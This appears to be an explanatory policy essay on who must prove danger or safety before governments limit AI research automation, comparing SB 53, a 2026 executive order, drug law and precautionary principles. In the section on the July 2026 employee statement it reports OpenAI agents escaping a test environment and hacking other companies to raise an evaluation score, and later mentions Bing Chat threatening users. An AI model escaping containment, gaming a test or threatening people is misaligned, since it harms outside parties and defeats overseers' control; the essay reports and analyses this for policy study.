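# Burden of proof and precaution in deciding whether to slow AI research automation

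## The decision and the parts of a burden of proof

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, now use their existing models for much of this work. Experts disagree about how much faster AI will improve as a result, and about how dangerous a large speed-up would be. Governments therefore have to decide whether to limit AI research automation before the experts agree on its effects. Waiting has the same effect as deciding against limits, because the work continues in the meantime.

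Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what, although people seldom put it that way. Two officials can draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and still disagree on what to do, because one thinks developers must show that their work is safe and the other thinks regulators must show that it is dangerous.

### How AI systems do AI research

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Until about 2023, people at the company did all of this work. Then they began copying snippets of code from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, models that can edit and run code themselves. An agent can now work for hours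 and pass parts of the job to other agents.

In one of Anthropic's engineering examples, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

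Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test has a fixed goal and a clear score, and models do best on that kind of task. In a more open-ended project, also from April 2026, Anthropic asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, over 800 hours of combined work and with about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and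 the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Choosing which problems deserve attention was still mostly a human job when Anthropic wrote about these results in June.

The worry about speed comes from a feedback loop. A company trains a model and puts it to work on code and experiments. Its researchers get through more experiments each month, so the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and that model then takes over more of the work. The name for this is recursive self-improvement: a loop in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. (Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and wrote in June that it was not there yet.)

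Some made-up numbers show why some people find the loop alarming and others doubt it. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation cuts the time for the next by a quarter. The first four generations take 12, 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, which is 33 months in total instead of 48. If this pattern continued, all later generations would fit within the first four years, however many there were. But it would break at some point, because chips and electricity take time to supply and some experiments can't be hurried. Now suppose that a tenth of the original working time has to stay at human speed. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the whole project could go at most ten times faster. Much of the disagreement is about whether some work has to stay at human speed, how much, and whether that share shrinks as models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates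 AI systems, notes in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen within months.

### How much of the work AI already does

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. In September 2026 the share was above 90%. That last figure comes from the company's share-offering filing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). According to the same filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

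Code is easier to automate than the rest of AI research. Across all of its AI research and development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks, which is appropriate because people still supervised the work and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to make the estimate. The company published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power, because it thinks outsiders need some view of what happens inside the labs.

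These numbers are quite reliable as a sign of direction, but the code figures are a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, when the per-engineer figure stood at 8 times the 2024 level, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without AI, and the company thought even that was a bit high. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter probably reflects the volume of code that agents produce more than the amount of useful work done. Anthropic also has a stake in these numbers, since it was preparing to sell shares while it published most of them. The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers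 found most informative.

### What the employees asked for in July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had until then been a leading advocate of going faster. He said afterwards that the world may have to pace AI development so that society has time to adapt, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

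A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means limiting the rate at which frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development.

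The statement had 1,324 signatures by August 2, according to the software developer Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has since argued for pacing in his own essays, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the text. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early tally of 1,095 signatories among roughly 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, or about 4%. The list is good evidence of what many senior people think but weak evidence about the staff as a whole, because most of them may just not have got round to signing.

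The signatories asked for the capacity to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which explains how so many people with different views could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when AI development would need to slow, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent. His argument is based on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Someone who thinks the danger is unproven can want the option as much as someone who is sure of the danger. Some people doubt that such an option is possible. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of one because some competitors would never slow (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

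In August 2026 IFP, a policy institute in Washington, pointed out that "pacing" could cover many different policies. It proposed giving companies that cross certain risk thresholds incentives to move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work or practical applications. Under this proposal, capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

The July statement leaves open what evidence would justify using the tools once they exist, and who would have to supply it.

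### The four parts of a burden of proof

A burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and it falls on the side that loses if the evidence is too weak. It has four parts: the claim to be proved, who must prove it, the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be), and the default (what happens while the burden is unmet).

The claim to be proved needs to be stated more carefully than it usually is. IFP found three separate claims in the July statement: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. IFP's researchers thought that the first was uncertain but had support in the data, and that the other two rested more on qualitative argument. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the next, so "prove that AI research automation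 is dangerous" is too vague a demand for anyone to tell whether it has been met.

Standards of proof vary widely. In a civil lawsuit, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than false. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In industries such as nuclear power, an operator may have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI companies have started to borrow this idea.

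The default tends to get the least attention, and it often decides the outcome. Suppose one small study hints that a new drug disturbs teenagers' sleep, another hints the same about a new feature on a social website, and both are too small to settle the question. The drug stays off the market because its manufacturer has to prove that it is safe and hasn't done so, while the feature stays online because its critics have to prove that it does harm and haven't done so.

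People have proposed the drug arrangement for AI, and one such proposal contains all four parts of a burden of proof. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released an open letter on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the signatories called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably.

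| | New drug | New website feature | Superintelligence, under the 2025 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to prove | The drug is safe and works | The feature harms users | Developers can build it safely and keep it under control |
| Who must prove it | The manufacturer | Whoever objects to it | Whoever wants to lift the ban |
| Standard of proof | Clinical trials that satisfy the regulator | Enough to win a lawsuit or persuade lawmakers | Broad scientific consensus, plus strong public support |
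| Default | The drug stays off the market | The feature stays online | The ban stays in force |

If a legislature reversed the last column, forbidding any limit on AI research until there was broad scientific consensus that the research is dangerous, the standard of proof would be as high as in the 2025 letter. Scientists are nowhere near consensus in either direction, so the letter's rule would produce an indefinite ban, while the legislature's would leave research unrestricted indefinitely. Under deep uncertainty, when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or even the possible outcomes, neither side can usually meet a demanding standard, so whoever sets the default has more or less made the decision.

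For frontier AI as a whole, the default today is that development continues. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticized this default in comments that thezvi quotes. He said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison shows how unusual the AI default is for something with such high stakes, but it proves less than Soares wants. A road authority can close a bridge on its own and drivers only have to take a detour, whereas no single government controls all frontier AI research, and slowing it could delay medicines and economic growth. Many experts would also dispute Soares's numbers.

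### False alarms and missed alarms

Whoever sets a burden of proof also chooses which mistakes to risk. A false alarm is acting against a danger that was not real, as when a government slows AI research that would have done no serious harm. A missed alarm is failing to act against a real danger.

Reducing missed alarms usually increases false alarms, and vice versa, because the evidence is noisy and someone has to set a threshold for acting on it. Suppose a regulator faces 100 situations, 20 of them dangerous, but can't tell which. With a low threshold, the regulator steps in on 18 of the dangerous cases and 24 of the 80 harmless ones, which makes 2 missed alarms and 24 false ones. With a higher threshold, it steps in on only 12 of the dangerous cases and 8 of the harmless ones, which makes 8 missed alarms and 8 false ones. Only better evidence, which separates the dangerous cases from the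 harmless ones more cleanly, can reduce both.

The evidence on AI research automation is noisy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. If a government had promised to act when the pace reached 1.5 times the earlier one, whether it acted would depend on which analysis it used.

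The burden of proof also changes the threshold for imposing limits. If regulators must prove danger to a high standard before they can limit anything, there will be fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. If developers must prove safety to a high standard before they can proceed, there will be more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. Which is better depends on how bad each mistake is and whether anyone can undo it.

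The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against serious harm without scientific certainty. Under some of these rules uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and under others it does not permit inaction. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, in which governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

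A government that works through the decision in order first settles who has to prove what, then chooses which version of the precautionary principle, if any, to apply. Next it has to interpret the experts' disagreement and compare the costs of slowing with the risks of continuing. It can calculate only after these steps, but it can do so even if the parties still dispute the probabilities. It also has to say in advance what would count as proof of safety or of danger, since otherwise each side will judge the evidence by whether it likes the result. Finally, it has to write a rule with a trigger, a time limit and a review.

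## Deciding who has to prove what

A legislature can make regulators show that AI research automation is dangerous, or make developers show that it is safe. It can also require no proof and rely on what companies volunteer.

Lawyers' rules of thumb for placing the burden of proof conflict here. The side that wants a change usually carries the burden, which would mean whoever wants limits. But legislatures sometimes put it on the side that holds the evidence or creates the risk, here the AI companies. The companies know how much research their agents do and what went wrong in testing, while outsiders mostly know what the companies publish.

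A law can also split the burden, requiring developers to supply the evidence while regulators still have to make the case for a limit. California's SB 53 and the European Union's chemicals law both do roughly this.

### The regulator must show danger

The leading American precedent concerns benzene, an industrial chemical and fuel component that can cause leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Much of the evidence linking benzene to leukemia came from people exposed to far higher levels, such as Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million. OSHA did not think it needed evidence about lower levels, because its policy was to presume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit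 as low as industry could manage. When it invited comments, it asked whether a limit of 1 part per million was feasible, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that Congress required OSHA to find a "significant risk" before it regulated. In his view, OSHA had instead presumed danger and made industry prove safety, which Congress had not authorized. A fifth justice voted to throw out the limit because Congress had given the agency too little guidance. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted the burden to industry in some other laws on toxic substances, so the decision does not stop a legislature from doing the same for AI.

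Stevens and two of his colleagues also wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk at 10 parts per million was more likely than not. It didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could lean toward overprotection when interpreting the data, as long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wasn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant.

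OSHA could perhaps have met this standard with its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that, on the most cautious assumptions, current exposure would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths in 30,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA refused to rely on any such estimate. It issued the same limit again in 1987 with a proper risk assessment, so the burden of proof had delayed the limit by nine years without changing it.

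The case for putting the burden of proof on regulators is that they could otherwise restrict almost anything, because nobody can prove that a chemical is harmless at every dose or that a computer program will never do damage. Having to estimate the size of a risk also pushes an agency to focus on the larger ones.

California had a version of this argument over AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill in their *Letter to CA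 state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and stressed that it would not have required developers to get a licence.

Several opponents of the bill said the evidence was too thin. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties, and pointed out that the bill relied on standard safety tests that did not exist yet (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). A week later, eight California Democrats in the House called the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

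Lofgren was right that there were no reliable tests for whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but without such tests, nobody could show that a model couldn't cause one either. She took the lack of tests as a reason to let development continue, whereas a drug regulator would have taken it as a reason to withhold approval.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and also that any rule "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not say how much evidence would be enough, or of what. OSHA at least had Stevens's one in a thousand to aim at, whereas supporters of AI regulation had no way of knowing when they would have satisfied Newsom. (Some of his objections had nothing to do with proof. He thought, for instance, that the bill covered only the largest models when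 small specialized ones might be just as dangerous.)

### When demanding evidence stops it from appearing

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the best-developed reply to the veto and the letters. They agree that policy needs evidence but point out that companies hold most of it and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. If regulators must show danger before they can require anything, they can't require disclosure either, so the evidence stays inside the companies. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

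Something similar happened in workplace regulation after the benzene decision. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills. They unanimously recommended medical checks on the workers, partly to protect the most susceptible and partly to collect the data still needed to estimate the risk accurately. In 1985 the Secretary of Labor applied the benzene test and found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce.

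Casper and his co-authors also compare the AI debate with those over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. I am wary of this comparison, if only because we now know how the tobacco debate ended.

 People have also demanded evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, and those cases are easier to forget.

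Their more useful contribution is to distinguish two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and have much smaller downsides if the danger turns out to be small. They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models with the government, even those never released, reporting on computing power and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these measures and the United States one.

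This seems right for registration and incident reports, which are mostly paperwork. It is less obviously right for some other measures, such as assessments by outside experts who need deep access to a company's systems. The argument also doesn't cover pacing, which is a substantive rule. Someone who wants to slow AI research automation still has to argue for that separately, though with better evidence.

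After the veto, California Governor Newsom convened experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 wrote those recommendations into law (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report before deploying a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

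The part of SB 53 most relevant to AI research automation concerns models that a company uses internally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the published framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use. Large developers must also send a state agency summaries of any assessments of those risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). These summaries can give the state information about models that no customer has used.

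But SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a project because a summary is alarming. According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so outside researchers can't check them. The maximum penalty is also very small for a company that spends billions on computing. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

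### Nobody has to prove anything

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, responded to its veto by saying that companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and seldom work out well for the public (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). The federal government has relied on such promises anyway. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release (PPC Land, 2026).

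The administration grew more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding flaws in software that Anthropic restricted who could use it. White House officials drafted an executive order under which developers could volunteer such models for government review up to 90 days before release, and Trump planned to sign it on May 21. That morning David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, phoned him to object, and Trump called off the signing. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would act as a "de facto licensing regime" and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn (2026) describes the episode in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

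Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It cut the review from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

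Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence, so a developer can release its model after 30 days whatever the officials have found. Nobody has to prove anything by the end of the review, though a longer review would give officials time to learn more and fix more software flaws.

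Thirty days may be too short even for that. Raul Brens Jr., one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), pointed out that the government took about 60 days to coordinate a response to Mythos. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft with the longer 90-day review but accepted that companies taking part would lose time to those that did not. They also doubted that the government had enough staff for such reviews, since companies had recently released six models within three months.

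Supporters of voluntary review say that it gives officials early access without conflict, and that companies know what to expect. Companies have some reason to cooperate, if only to avoid stricter rules. A voluntary scheme is also much quicker to set up than a law, which matters when models change every few months.

Sacks's worry about a later administration was reasonable, because one president's executive order can't bind the next. A future president could drop the ban on mandatory licensing and keep the testing system. But a future president could also build a licensing system without the voluntary one, and might do so in a hurry after an accident. Frazier and Rozenshtein make this argument, and think that opposing careful review now makes panicked review later more likely.

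The least careful developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the gaps in the order, along with criteria that might cover too few models. The criteria are the bigger problem for AI research automation. The order covers models according to their hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

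A less obvious weakness is that governments still intervene when they are alarmed, but without a rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. In May, Kahn reported that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. OpenAI did not face the same scrutiny when it widened access to a model that was almost as capable, according to its own tests and those of a British government institute. No published rule set out what either company had to show, or to whom.

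The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, 2026, applies the voluntary approach to the companies' internal work. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

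The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text mentions future laws only as a possibility. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but described it as "a start". Unlike the executive order, it covers training, so the auditor could catch problems in a model that is still doing research inside the company. But the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the research is safe to continue. If the auditor finds a serious failure, nobody outside the company can use the accord to make the company stop.

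Much then depends on whether managers listen to their own staff. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The developer must show safety first

A change in the default gave American drug law its present form. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days if the agency had not objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Doctors in Europe then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

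In 1962, Congress amended the law to require manufacturers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It also barred them from selling a drug until the FDA approved it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if the agency did nothing.

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in 2007, is weaker. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year has to register it and supply data on its hazards, with more data for larger quantities. The rule is "no data, no market". For most chemicals, though, registration does not mean that anyone has judged them safe, and authorities that want to restrict one still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies need permission for each use only for certain especially hazardous substances.

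The main argument for making companies prove safety is that it gives them a reason to pay for research, since they can't sell a product until they have shown it is safe. If regulators have to prove danger instead, a company can benefit from not knowing whether its product is harmful. Companies also know their own systems best, and frontier AI companies have more money and computing power for testing than any regulator.

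The same incentive gives a company reason to choose tests that are likely to make its product look good and to hide bad results, so a regulator needs the skill and access to check the work. REACH originally required the authorities to examine only 5% of registration files in depth. Delay also harms people, in drugs as in AI, because they wait longer for products that would have helped them.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 letter, calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support. This standard would be hard to apply because the signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists had reached consensus. Some of the evidence might also have to come from systems close to those banned, so the ban could block the evidence needed to lift it. Casper and his co-authors describe the same problem with the burden of proof reversed. The signatories could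 reply that scientists can learn a lot from weaker models, and that if they can't learn enough that way, building stronger ones is too dangerous. That position is consistent, but it means accepting that the ban might be permanent. Public support is a matter of consent, so technical evidence could not satisfy that condition.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission made a more modest request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but nobody signed for the United States or China, where the leading developers are based. The call is not a law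 and does not set a result that a model must achieve, so a company could get a worrying test result and release the model anyway without departing from the text. Drug companies bear a much heavier burden because they must pass their tests as well as carry them out.

China already requires developers to pass an evaluation before release, according to Matt Petit, another of the Atlantic Council's experts. The authorities there check for political conformity as well as safety. This is a fair warning about approval powers in general, because officials who can withhold permission for one reason may start withholding it for others.

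### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for research without releasing it, so testing before release leaves a gap that matters more for AI research automation than for most other uses of AI.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and immediately puts it to work on the successor. In July it decides to sell the model, and a regulator takes three months to test it. Customers get access in October. By then the model has been doing research for nine months, and the successor may be nearly ready. The test has delayed the public's use of the model without slowing the feedback loop. Testing could even make matters worse if a company decided release was too much trouble and kept its best models for internal research.

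Drug law offers a partial answer because it applies before a drug is ready for sale. A US company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal data, then wait 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial can begin. An equivalent rule for AI might require a developer to submit evidence before it gives a new model a large role in its own research. The regulator could stop the project, but would not block everything by accident if it was slow or understaffed. Because internal use has no public launch, the regulator would also need inspectors or records to find out when it had begun. A law could also leave the burden with the regulator at first and move it to the developer once a model crossed some capability threshold.

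SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring companies to report on internal risks, and the White House Accord partly covers it by calling for controls during training, but neither requires a company to show anything before the research starts.

### Liability after the harm

A government can let companies go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause, instead of deciding in advance who must prove danger or safety. Victims then bear the burden of proof after the harm has happened. Under a negligence rule, they must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, while under strict liability they only have to prove that its activity caused the harm.

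Making a company pay for the damage it causes has advantages when the harm is of an ordinary size. Regulators don't have to predict which projects will go wrong, and the company, which knows most about its own risks, has a reason to reduce them. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and the company could afford to pay. Its expected bill is $20 million, so it gains by buying any safeguard that removes the risk for less than that.

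Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harms that exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Spending $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large harms, but insurers can also run out of money, and no one would be left to sue after human extinction.

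Proof could also be hard to find in smaller disasters. If one model helped design another, and a different company then adapted the second model, a victim might struggle to show whose decision caused the damage. Lawsuits take years, and the concern about AI research automation is that capabilities could change a great deal in months.

Liability can also discourage companies from writing down what they know. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report possible defects by email, because the emails may help the other side in court. They cite a 1981 judgment against Ford as a case where a company's internal discussion of risks counted against it. A legal duty to document risks, like the one in SB 53, makes it harder for a company to protect itself by keeping no records. Liability therefore works better when combined with disclosure, although disclosure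 doesn't make a company able to pay damages.

### The burden under each instrument

Most of the AI instruments leave out at least one part of the burden of proof, usually the standard of proof. Without that standard, it is hard to tell how demanding an instrument would be in practice.

| Instrument | Claim to prove | Who must prove it | Standard of proof | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene decision (1980) | Exposure at the existing limit poses a significant risk | The regulator | More likely than not | The existing limit stays |
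| Veto of SB 1047 (2024) | AI poses dangers that justify the proposed rule | Supporters of the rule | "Empirical evidence and science", with no stated threshold | Development goes on without the rule |
| SB 53 (2025) | No safety claim, but large developers must disclose their plans, risk assessments and incidents | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | None for safety | Development goes on |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead, after a voluntary review of up to 30 days |
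| White House Accord (2026) | The company's safety controls work | The company, to its auditor and board | Not stated | Development goes on |
| Drug amendments (1962) | The drug is safe and works | The manufacturer | Adequate and well-controlled studies | The drug stays off the market |
| REACH (2007), ordinary registration | The company has supplied the required hazard data | The manufacturer or importer | A complete file | No data, no sale |
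| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Developers can build superintelligence safely and control it | Whoever wants to lift the ban | Broad scientific consensus, plus strong public support | The ban stays in force |
| Governments' call (2026) | None stated, but companies must test models and admit independent evaluators | The developer has to test | Not stated | Not stated |
| Liability | The company caused the harm and, under a negligence rule, was careless | The victim | Usually more likely than not | Development goes on, and the company pays afterwards |

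## Choosing a version of the precautionary principle

Once a government has decided who has to prove what, it still has to decide how much evidence is enough and what to do once it has that much. Each version of the precautionary principle answers both questions. The answers vary so widely that one government could restrict AI research while another left it alone, and both could claim to follow the principle.

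### Two wordings and what they require

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that all versions of the precautionary principle have the same three blanks to fill in: how bad the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what response follows when both conditions are met. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two best-known wordings, which fill them in very differently.

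Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration covers only "serious or irreversible damage". It stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions, but they can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as that a measure costs too much or probably wouldn't work.

The Wingspread Statement came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It covers any activity that "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, however minor the harm. It calls for precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

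| | Rio (weak) | Wingspread (strong) | Weak version for AI research automation | Strong version for AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | People lose control of AI systems, or something comparably bad happens | Any harm to people from automated research |
| Evidence | Less than full certainty | Less than full certainty | Credible grounds for concern | Some sign of a threat |
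| Response | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent prove its case | Don't reject affordable safeguards just because the danger is unproven | Companies stop automating research until they show that it is safe |

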